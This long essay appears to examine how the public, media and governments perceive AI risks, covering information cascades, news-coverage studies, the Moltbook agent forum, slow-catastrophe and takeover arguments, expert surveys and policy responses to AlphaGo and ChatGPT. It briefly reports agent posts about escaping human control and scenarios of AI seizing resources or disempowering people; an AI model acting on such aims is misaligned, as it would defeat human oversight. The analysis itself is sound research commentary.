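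An example with invented numbers shows how little evidence such a consensus may contain. Suppose people decide one at a time whether an AI product is dangerous, starting from even odds. Each person has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. They can also see what earlier people concluded, but not the evidence those people had. If the first two people both say "dangerous", the third should agree even if her own evidence points to "safe":

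odds of danger = 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, which is a probability of 70%

(This assumes that the second person would have followed his own evidence if it had conflicted with the first person's answer.) The third person would have said "dangerous" whatever her evidence was, so the fourth person learns nothing new from her answer. He faces the same choice she did, and so does everyone after him. A thousand people can agree based on only two people's evidence. If the product is safe, the first two people will both be wrong 9% of the time.

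Nobody in this example makes a mistake, and Kuran and Sunstein stress that joining such a cascade can be rational. But it would be wrong to treat a thousand opinions formed this way as a thousand pieces of evidence. Such a consensus is also fragile. If someone published one test result pointing to "safe", even one no more reliable than each person's private evidence, the next person whose own evidence also pointed to "safe" would return to even odds.

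The other motive is to protect one's reputation. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still express concern, because calm could look like indifference. Each person who does this makes the consensus look stronger and disagreement harder for the next person. As doubters go quiet, arguments against the claim become harder to recall, and some people eventually stop doubting it.

The same process can hide a real danger. If people treat anyone who warns about global warming as a fanatic, those who agree with the warning may keep quiet. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, companies and others who publicise selected incidents to start a cascade. Such campaigns can spread false alarms or break this kind of silence, and many of the campaigners sincerely believe what they say.

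### Telling a cascade from a well-founded alarm

A real emergency can also produce sudden, widespread alarm, so speed and scale don't show that people are caught in a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein's account suggests some better checks:

- Trace the claim to its sources. Fifty articles about one screenshot add little to the screenshot, but three laboratories that find the same fault separately provide much stronger evidence.
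- Ask people who have examined the system themselves, since they have less need to rely on what others think.
- Compare what people say in public with what they say anonymously. A large gap suggests that they fear the cost of disagreeing.
- See whether people change their minds when good new evidence appears.

These checks are imperfect for AI. People who build AI systems have direct knowledge of them, but they also spend their days with colleagues who may share their views. Kuran and Sunstein point out that a cascade can stay within one group, which could happen among AI developers or committed critics.

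The checks also show only how a belief spread. People can pick up a true belief from their friends or reach a false one on their own, so whether the alarm is justified still depends on the evidence about the danger.

### Which AI risks reach the public

Coverage of AI in the *New York Times* was mostly optimistic for three decades, which we would not expect if the news mainly amplified fear. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than 3 million of the newspaper's articles published between 1986 and 2016, and paid online workers to label over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. Coverage grew sharply from late 2009, and both kinds of article became more common.

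The share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of humans losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. But the workers who labeled the articles found only 231 such mentions in 30 years. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of three workers saw it, and when they checked this method on worries about military AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. They found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015. That suggests the trend wasn't limited to one newspaper, but it doesn't show whether Reddit users were reacting to the news coverage or to the events it covered.

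Experts seem to have played a large part in spreading this fear. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (Neri and Cozman, 2020) applied the amplification theory to Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. It found that people mostly associated AI risk with threats to human existence, an association that became popular after the last quarter of 2014. In December of that year, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end mankind. Neri and Cozman concluded that the change was driven by experts' public statements rather than actual disasters.

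This fits Kasperson and colleagues' claim that a message with little evidence can still spread if its source is prestigious. Hawking was famous, but AI was not his field. However, the finding doesn't show that people were wrong to listen. Nobody can wait for an extinction to check the warnings, so it is reasonable to consult informed opinion. But a warning from someone who has studied the problem is better evidence than one from someone who is merely well known, and a count of tweets doesn't distinguish between them.

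More recent coverage has included a much wider range of harms. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that described at least one negative effect of AI. They used a language model to sort the effects into seven categories, and one article could fall into several. The table shows the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each of the four categories with figures reported for all six countries.

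| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |

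Malicious use, which includes cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns, received the most coverage in four of the six countries. These stories have culprits and often victims, so this is roughly what we would expect if journalists preferred drama. But in the United States and South Africa, social, economic and environmental harm received the most coverage, and that category includes slow changes such as rising inequality. It could also include a story about one company laying off its staff, so its high ranking doesn't prove that journalists covered the slow changes well. Harm from relying too much on AI or losing control over one's own decisions received the least coverage, at 9.3% of articles overall.

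None of these figures shows which risks the news exaggerates, because most AI harms have no equivalent of death statistics. The sample is also incomplete. Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they identified, partly because many were behind paywalls.

Coverage of the same category can also give readers different examples to remember. In the United States, 36% of articles from right-leaning outlets mentioned discrimination or toxic content, compared with 25% from left-leaning ones, though the right-leaning sample was only about 460 articles. Right-leaning outlets complained, for instance, that Google's Gemini had shown America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets described how police arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after facial recognition software misidentified her as a carjacking suspect. Two readers could both say that AI bias is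 common while thinking of different victims. Kuran and Sunstein would expect separate cascades in a division like this, but a study of articles can't show what readers came to believe.

### Dutch news and its readers

The Dutch panel study by Dubèl and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam did measure readers' beliefs. The researchers analysed 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that appeared in Dutch newspapers and news sites between January and October 2023. They combined these with the panel members' reading habits to estimate how much positive or negative news each person had seen in the four weeks before each survey:

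exposure = the sum, over all outlets, of days read per week × number of ChatGPT articles × average tone

Tone runs from −1 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). If someone reads a newspaper five days a week and it has published ten articles with an average tone of −0.2, their score for that newspaper is 5 × 10 × −0.2 = −10.

Reading more news about ChatGPT helped people learn that it existed. Among those who hadn't heard of it, the researchers' model predicted that 54% of people with high news exposure (one standard deviation above average) would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of people with low exposure (one standard deviation below). But the tone of the news did not detectably change people's views of ChatGPT's effect on society. The estimated effect of negative news was −0.01 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.04, so a large effect is unlikely.

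The amount of news coverage rose at first and then declined, and the proportion of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell over the period. Dubèl and colleagues concluded that neither the media nor the public had panicked.

On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (better), the average answer was 3.58 in January and February, 3.32 in March and April, 3.54 in the summer and 3.59 in the autumn. The spring dip came around the time OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent figures called for a pause in AI development. The researchers' model compares each answer with the same person's previous one, so its trend starts in the spring. The improvement the researchers found therefore seems to be mostly a recovery from that dip.

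The dip was small, about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. It may reflect alarm that faded within a few months. It may also have come partly from people who had only just heard of ChatGPT and liked it less.

The study is good evidence against a lasting panic caused by the media in the Netherlands that year, but weaker evidence that news coverage has no effect on opinion. The researchers knew which outlets people usually read but not which articles, and such imprecision tends to hide real effects. Their method also relies on differences between readers. If every outlet carried the same alarming story, or people who missed it heard about it from friends, everyone's opinion could shift together and the comparison would not detect the change. And since no panic occurred, the study couldn't test whether the media cause the panics that do happen.

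### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is an online forum whose users are supposed to be AI agents. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the agents appeared to swap code and gossip about their human owners. Some posts expressed a desire to break free from human enslavement, according to TechRadar's *AI agent social media network Moltbook is a security disaster*. The posts spread well beyond the site, with help from well-known people in AI. The Biggish, a technology news site, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calling it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. ("Takeoff" refers to AI rapidly becoming much more powerful.)

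*Hacking Moltbook*, an investigation published on 2 February by the cybersecurity firm Wiz, reports that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, and people could easily post while pretending to be agents. Gal Nagli, who leads Wiz's work on exposed systems, told Fortune (2026) that he had also been able to edit any existing post.

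These findings made the posts unreliable as evidence, but they didn't show that people had written them. One person can run 88 agents that write all their own posts, so the share of posts written by people can't be worked out from the number of owners. According to an earlier Fortune article (2026), Nagli described the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots", which is a claim about who controlled the agents.

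Even a genuine post about escaping would have been weak evidence of a plot. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about rebellious machines, so an agent on a forum for agents might well write such a post whether or not it would ever try to escape. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and someone who became much more afraid of an AI uprising after reading these posts probably overreacted.

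The security flaws were better evidence of danger. Moltbook had left its database open, so anyone on the internet could read and change it. The database contained private messages, email addresses and 1.5 million credentials, which attackers could have used to impersonate agents. The site's creator, Matt Schlicht, had said AI wrote all of its code. Moltbook secured the data within hours of hearing from Wiz, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but the same kind of mistake could expose other services that people build quickly with AI.

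The security researchers considered the flaws more serious than the doubts about who was posting. The flaws made the news, but only after the posts about enslavement had been circulating for days. Counting articles and shares would show how much less attention the flaws received.

Kasperson and colleagues' theory fits this sequence fairly well. The posts were dramatic, drew on familiar images of machine rebellion and seemed to reveal something new about AI. A famous researcher also helped spread the excitement. A leaky database, like a train crash, is a familiar kind of failure that doesn't seem to point to anything worse.

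Kuran and Sunstein's theory only partly fits this case. Readers couldn't check who had written a post, so they had reason to rely on other people's reactions, which rested on very little evidence. But there is no sign that sceptics kept quiet to protect their reputations. Wiz published its findings within a week of the launch, and several news outlets reported them straight away.

The reports about Moltbook describe what people posted and how some prominent people reacted, so they can't show whether the wider public became more afraid of AI or more impressed by it. To find out, researchers would have needed to survey people before the posts spread, at their peak, and after Wiz's report, and to ask whether they had heard of the site. The last survey would have mattered most, because it would have shown whether people who had believed the posts returned to their earlier views after learning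 how easily a person could have written them.

Jones's daily survey of Americans was running at the time, but it was too small to detect month-to-month shifts of less than eight points. If 10% of Americans had read about Moltbook, about four in five of those readers would have had to change their answer to produce a shift that large. Pew's measure of concern barely changed between June 2025 and June 2026, so any national effect of Moltbook was probably small or short-lived, unless something else offset it.

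## AI risks that lack a striking example

Moltbook's leaky database attracted less attention than the posts about rebellion, but it was still an event that reporters could write about. Some harms never produce such an event. If a lending program turns down slightly too many applicants from one neighbourhood, no single refusal looks wrong, and most of the people affected never learn that software harmed them. If people judge dangers by the cases they can recall, they are likely to neglect harms like this one. Several writers on AI argue that slow, diffuse harms could even add up to a catastrophe.

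### Three accounts of slow catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could destroy civilisation. A "decisive" catastrophe is abrupt, such as a superintelligent AI seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. An "accumulative" catastrophe builds up from smaller disruptions that weaken society until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

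Kasirzadeh's example of a slow catastrophe is set in 2040. By then, years of manipulation, hacked household devices, surveillance and mass unemployment have worn away people's trust and security. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, and riots and wars follow. Only the cyberattack and its aftermath are dramatic, so people who wait for a striking case will get one when it is too late to act.

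Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, had already criticised research on human extinction for concentrating on single, spectacular events. They broke the risk into three parts:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside danger, vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do harm, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake is a hazard, but it threatens a city only if the buildings can't withstand it and the city lies in an earthquake zone. Risk is the product of all three, so halving the vulnerability would reduce it as much as halving the hazard.

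Liu and colleagues suggest that unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda could make the public so distrustful that countries can no longer cooperate against other dangers, such as climate change. Together, these trends could leave humanity less able to survive a catastrophe that threatens everyone, even though none of them would kill everyone.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that needs no triggering event. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, companies will need fewer workers, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to voters. Any company that keeps people in charge may lose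 out to competitors that don't. Companies that profit from AI can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to protect their position through politics.

People might not notice that they were losing influence, because the economy could grow quickly and many of them could become richer at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues add that society's reliance on human labour is easy to overlook "because we have never seen its absence". This is close to an argument from availability, since people can't recall what happens when that reliance ends.

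### The same mechanism, the opposite complaint

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, argued that people neglect the risk of sudden extinction because it has never happened to humanity, so they have no example to remember. He also drew on Kates's observation that managers on flood plains did not worry about floods larger than those they had recently seen. Dams and levees prevent small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions. The rare flood that gets through then does so much more damage that the average yearly damage rises. Like the flood plain managers, people who get used to minor AI failures may treat them as the worst that AI can do.

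Yudkowsky also relied on Lichtenstein and colleagues' findings about causes of death, but later studies have mostly failed to confirm that how dramatic a cause is distorts people's estimates of how often it kills. The flood evidence is more relevant, but it concerns a danger that people have at least seen on a small scale. Never having seen an event is also some evidence that it is rare, but this evidence is weak for AI because earlier systems were too limited to cause a catastrophe.

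Kasirzadeh and Yudkowsky can both be right if people neglect dangers for more than one reason. Nobody can remember an AI takeover, but films have made one easy to imagine. A gradual loss of human influence is hard to remember or imagine. People who judge risks by memory would therefore neglect both dangers, while those who judge by imagination would mainly neglect the gradual loss. Without evidence about which people use, anyone can cite the availability heuristic to claim that the public ignores the risk they themselves worry about most.

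### Undramatic harms and present-day harms

The neglect argument depends on the distinction between AI risks that have a striking case or image and those that don't. This is different from the distinction between present harms and future catastrophes, which people often draw when arguing about AI. This table roughly sorts six AI risks by both.

| Risk | When | Striking case or image |
|---|---|---|
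| Police arrest the wrong person because of facial recognition | Now | Yes, such as the arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant |
| Lending or hiring software slightly disadvantages one group | Now | Rarely |
| People slowly become dependent on chatbots | Now | Rarely |
| Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen | Mostly future | Yes, an outbreak |
| AI seizes control from humans | Future | Yes, from films |
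| People gradually lose influence over the economy and government | Mostly future | No |

A risk can gain a striking example even when the risk itself has barely changed. Dependence on chatbots had few well-known victims until the news covered Adam Raine's suicide. The first two rows both describe biased software, but only one describes software whose errors lead to an arrest that a newspaper can report.

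Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe don't distract readers from present harms. But they compared present harms with future ones, and many present harms have striking cases, so their finding does little to test the argument that people neglect risks without such cases.

### What people say they worry about

Drama alone doesn't determine which AI risks people worry about, since extinction usually isn't their top concern. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) lists jobs, privacy and criminal misuse as the top concerns. In an October 2025 Roy Morgan poll, 25% of Australians polled said AI presented a risk of human extinction within two decades, up from 20% in 2023. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people worldwide worry most about cybersecurity, closely followed by manipulation, privacy and job losses, and less about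 bias and inaccuracy.

Job losses are a problem for the argument that risks without a striking example are neglected, because they can spread slowly and still worry people a great deal. This is possibly because people know others who have lost jobs. Deaths among acquaintances predicted people's estimates of deaths better than news coverage did, and personal contact may matter in the same way here. Few people know of anyone turned down by a biased lending program, because applicants seldom find out why they were refused.

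How people rank their concerns also depends on the question. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* describes a survey in which people named preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" as the government's first priority for AI. In another round of the same survey, 80% of 933 Australians supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, as Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. People may rarely think about catastrophe but take it very seriously when a pollster asks about it.

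### Experts and the public on 71 scenarios

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 scenarios for what AI might do within ten years (*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*). Each person rated 15 scenarios chosen at random. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −100 (low risk, or will not happen) to 100 (high risk, or will happen). The risk ranks, out of 71, are calculated from the published averages.

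| In ten years, AI… | Risk, experts | Risk, public | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 78 (1st) | 68 (1st) | 91 | 68 |
| independently writes news | 70 (4th) | 50 (14th) | 81 | 56 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 62 (7th) | 38 (joint 35th) | 67 | 13 |
| divides society | 58 (10th) | 47 (20th) | 44 | 42 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 (16th) | 49 (18th) | 57 | 46 |
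| can no longer be controlled by humans | 44 (18th) | 57 (8th) | −24 | 18 |
| destroys humanity | 31 (23rd) | 42 (28th) | −76 | −20 |
| leads to personal loneliness | 18 (39th) | 40 (32nd) | −22 | 26 |
| makes society lazy | 10 (47th) | 38 (joint 35th) | −4 | 27 |

The public rated the risks higher than the experts did overall, averaging 35 against 19. A higher public rating for one scenario therefore doesn't show that drama influenced the rating. Comparing ranks, as Pachur did with causes of death, removes this general difference.

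Some of the ranks fit the neglect argument. The experts ranked AI that favours certain groups 7th, while the public ranked it 35th. Loss of control was 18th for the experts and 8th for the public. Other ranks don't fit. The public ranked the destruction of humanity slightly lower than the experts did, and ranked loneliness and laziness higher, although both would build up slowly. The two groups ranked job losses almost the same.

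Drama seems to play a larger role in the likelihood ratings. The experts thought the average scenario was more likely than the public did, but they thought the destruction of humanity was much less likely. However, they also thought loneliness and laziness were less likely, so drama can't be the whole explanation.

These comparisons are rough. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so a gap of less than about 25 points in a single row could easily be due to chance. Brauner and colleagues also asked how risky each development would be "for yourself personally". Someone who doesn't expect to face discrimination could reasonably rate biased AI as a low personal risk and still think it a serious problem for society.

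The survey also named every danger. Someone who never thinks about biased software can still call it risky when a question mentions it, so a survey like this can miss the neglect it might be used to detect. In *Rethinking AI literacy education in higher education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) found that 139 students of computer science, data science and other subjects were much more concerned about concrete risks named in the questions than about risks that were abstract or embedded in a scenario. Those specialising in AI were more aware of the named risks but recognised fewer of the risks in the scenarios.

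This suggests that people can know about a risk and still fail to notice it in practice, but it doesn't show that a lack of memorable cases is the reason. Naming a risk may simply tell students they are supposed to worry about it.

### A better test

A better test would rank one list of AI risks by recorded incidents, news coverage, public concern and expert assessment, then compare the four rankings. Nobody appears to have done this, but the expert ranking exists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning.

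The experts expected the most severe harm over five years to come from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no new precautions. "Catastrophe" included financial losses above $100 billion, so it could fall far short of extinction. Two of these five risks, competition and the concentration of power, are slow processes without an obvious striking example, so experts don't seem to overlook undramatic risks in general.

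If a lack of striking cases causes neglect, undramatic risks should rank lower in news coverage and public concern than in expert assessment. To test this, researchers would need a separate group of participants to rate how dramatic each risk is, because researchers who did the rating themselves could sort the risks to suit their theory. They would also need to measure public concern with an open question, such as "What worries you about AI?", because a list would remind people of risks they had forgotten.

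Even then, the experts' ranking may contain the same bias, because experts read the news too. Five years may also be too short for the slowest harms to show up in their estimates. With only 24 risks, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 between drama and neglect could easily be due to chance.

### Incident databases come from the news

The ranking by recorded incidents would be the hardest to get right. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), two of the main public sources, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, collect their incidents from news articles. Any match between news coverage and recorded incidents would therefore partly reflect their shared source.

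The databases rely on the news because they have few other sources. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that laws in the European Union and California make some AI companies report serious incidents, but don't require anyone to publish the reports. Most uses of AI fall outside any reporting system.

Definitions of an AI incident also exclude slow harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) used two databases that define an incident as a single event, one of which also requires the event to be "sudden". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that it probably undercounts growing dependence and subtle persuasion because these harms rarely produce an event to report.

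Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number of recorded incidents mixes three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose a slow harm affects 10,000 people and one case in 1,000 reaches a database, while a dramatic harm affects 20 people and half of the cases do. Each produces ten records, although the slow harm affects 500 times as many people. (The numbers are invented.)

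Even for one specific harm, the number of entries can differ greatly from the estimated number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among users who had sought support. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries described many people at once, so the estimated number of harms that year was between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the apparent increase came from reports that covered whole groups of users, and the 2024 entries included no such reports.

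The bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that public attention to AI leads to more reports, but that journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases also overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. Researchers can't measure media attention by counting the articles attached to each incident because, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), that number often depends on one enthusiastic volunteer who submits many of them.

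A ranking of harms would be more reliable if it used sources that don't depend on journalists, such as vehicle crash records and drug safety registers. To measure a slow harm such as dependence on chatbots, researchers could survey a representative sample of users every year instead of relying on someone to report an incident.

### Other reasons for neglect

People may also neglect slow harms because nobody is clearly responsible for them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event. After a car crash, investigators can ask who built the car and who was driving. But if thousands of companies each hand over a few more decisions to AI, no one company causes the result. Saeri and colleagues note that even well-understood risks can persist when responsibility is spread across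 many parties. Their experts thought AI users were among the most vulnerable, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing the risks.

Weak measurement is another explanation. A government can't easily set a limit on lost human influence if nobody knows how to measure it, and officials may mistake missing data for safety. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would monitor different sectors and share warnings, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. Kasirzadeh admits that this needs a lot of development.

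These explanations call for different remedies. If people lack examples, campaigners could tell them about a single victim, as in Ward's experiment with stories about AI dangers. Such a story would do little if people already worry but no official is responsible for acting, or if nobody can tell whether the problem is getting worse. An experiment could help separate the explanations by giving some participants a story about one person, others reliable figures on how common the harm is, and others the name of an agency that could deal with it. The researchers would then measure participants' concern and support for action.

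Some people may also give these risks little attention because they doubt the arguments. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. Workers could strike, voters could elect governments that restrict AI, and countries could take different paths. Jedlička thinks a slide toward catastrophe would probably meet serious opposition.

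This objection is too strong against Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and explain that it might fail because AI could weaken strikes, elections and consumer pressure at the same time. But they don't show that it would fail. A reader who finds each step plausible can still doubt that all of them will happen, and that reader's low concern would come from judging the argument rather than from the lack of a memorable example.

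The share of US national income that goes to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century. A large, lasting fall as AI spread would support Kulveit and colleagues' claim that economies can stop depending on human labour, though it wouldn't show that people had lost control of their governments. If the share held steady even after AI could do most jobs, their argument would be much weaker.

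## AI milestones and government policy

Slow harms also have trouble getting onto governments' agendas. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon argued that statistics about a problem are often not enough to make officials act, and that most problems need a push from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. He called such a push a focusing event. It is easy to find a plan or law that followed a famous AI milestone, but harder to show that the milestone caused it.

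### Focusing events and policy windows

In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain how focusing events fit into Kingdon's wider theory. Problems compete for officials' attention, advocates keep solutions ready, and elections and the national mood change what is politically possible. When all three align, a "policy window" opens and advocates can get their solution adopted. The theory implies that much of what a government announces after an event existed before it.

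Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed the idea so that researchers could measure it. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or shows that harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell in advance which events will change the agenda.

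Birkland, in *After Disaster*, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. An AI milestone usually harms no one, so it can meet his definition of a focusing event only as a sign of future harm, such as falling behind a rival country, and somebody has to persuade officials to see it that way.

Even disasters often lead to little change in policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 did break a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But school shootings, which get just as much attention, seldom change the law because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also warn that a new law doesn't prove that anyone learned from the event, since many such laws just send more money to existing programmes.

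### AlphaGo and South Korea's trillion won

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game Go. Two days after the match ended, President Park Geun-hye held a hastily arranged meeting with AI experts and called AlphaGo a wake-up call, according to HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*. The government promised to spend 1 trillion won ($840 million) on AI by 2020, and six large companies, including Samsung and Hyundai, agreed to join a new research centre.

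The government would probably have spent most of the money it pledged in March anyway. *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a paper by 이, a researcher at a government science-planning institute, projected from the 2016 budget that the state would spend 744.1 billion won on AI research between 2016 and 2020. The pledge therefore added about 260 billion won, roughly a quarter of the total pledged. In August the government announced a 768 billion won AI project, but it is unclear how much of that overlapped with the March pledge. Ministries and companies competed hard for the grants, and some relabelled existing projects as AI.

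Many of the ideas also predated the match. *Trend Analysis and National Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, 2016) was accepted two days before the first game and mentioned AlphaGo only in passing. Kim described Exobrain, a ten-year government programme that had been developing software to advise professionals since 2013. He complained that the science ministry's AI projects averaged less than 200 million won each and had to show results quickly. Kim called for long-term basic research, large flagship projects and a new office under the president to direct AI policy.

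Park had some reason for alarm. Machine learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, received 2.9 billion won, about 2% of the 135.2 billion won AI research budget for 2016, while brain science received 47.6 billion. Kim had already reported that South Korea produced only about 0.6% of the papers at three leading machine learning conferences. The match drew attention to a weakness that specialists had documented, so the response looks more like a late correction than an overreaction.

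Japan offers a rough idea of what South Korea might have done without the match. Kim reports that the Japanese government had declared 2016 the first year of AI and roughly doubled its AI research budget before Lee Sedol lost. South Korea might also have increased its spending within a year or two. The match's clearest effect was on timing, since South Korea announced its five-year spending plan two days after the match.

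The spending continued, unlike precautions after a flood, which tend to fade. Park lost office in March 2017, but in May 2018 her successor's government announced a further 2.2 trillion won for AI by 2022, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea to invest KRW 2.2 trillion in AI sector by 2022* (2018). The Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) set aside 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI in a single year, up 50% from the year before. That category is broader than the one in the 2016 pledge, so the totals aren't directly comparable. By then the government also had newer reasons to spend, including other countries' AI plans.

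### Was AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment"?

In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the shock led the United States to spend heavily on science and space. Many writers say AlphaGo had a similar effect on China. The program beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. In *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, points out that the government published its national AI plan less than two months later. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

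In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) calls AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol a turning point, but rejects as a myth the idea that China's AI planning began with its 2017 plan. The order of events helps test the claim that the match was China's "Sputnik moment" for AI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2015 | The head of the search company Baidu proposes a national AI project called China Brain |
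| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April–May 2016 | Chinese ministries issue a robotics plan and a three-year AI plan |
| July 2016 | China lists 15 scientific "megaprojects", none of them on AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes two reports on AI, including a research strategy |
| February 2017 | China adds AI as the 16th megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | China's State Council publishes the national AI plan |

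Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have started the shift, because China had made AI a megaproject three months earlier. Lee Sedol's defeat is a better candidate, but AI still wasn't on the megaproject list four months later, and it was added only after the White House reports. Ding notes that Chinese policymakers used American AI strategy as a reference point, so those reports could have mattered as much as Lee's match. The dates are also consistent with Chinese officials reacting to AlphaGo at once and taking a year to agree on a programme.

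The Sputnik story has less evidence behind it than its frequent repetition suggests. Ding, Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) and CNAS (2017), an American security think tank, all rely on the same *New York Times* report, in which two professors who had advised the government described the matches' effect. The two were well placed to know, but they are only two witnesses, and advisers who want money for AI have a reason to tell a dramatic story. Axios also reports that Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's defeat. A match that the public could not watch live could still have shaken officials, but it fits Birkland's definition poorly.

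China would probably have produced a national AI plan even without AlphaGo. Ding considers economic benefit the main driver of China's AI policy, and reports that the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan. According to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. AlphaGo may have made the plan earlier or more ambitious. The plan's final targets are for 2030 and include a core AI industry with an output of 1 trillion yuan.

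### ChatGPT and the EU AI Act

The European Union was already writing its AI Act when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The model behind ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI model, meaning that people can use it for many different tasks. Successive drafts of the Act show how the law's treatment of such models changed.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
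| November 2021 | Draft by the member states' negotiators | Putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring it under the law |
| May 2022 | New draft by the negotiators | Some of the duties for high-risk AI would apply |
| 6 December 2022 | Member states' agreed position | Some high-risk duties would apply, with the details left for later |
| June 2023 | European Parliament's position | Separate duties for "foundation models", with extra ones for AI that generates text or images |
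| December 2023 | Political agreement on the law | Documentation and copyright duties for nearly all such models, and safety duties for the most powerful |

EU member states adopted their position six days after ChatGPT's launch, but they had negotiated the rules in it over the previous year, so the EU would probably have regulated general-purpose AI in some form without ChatGPT. But these earlier rules were much vaguer and borrowed from rules for products with a specific purpose, such as software that screens job applicants.

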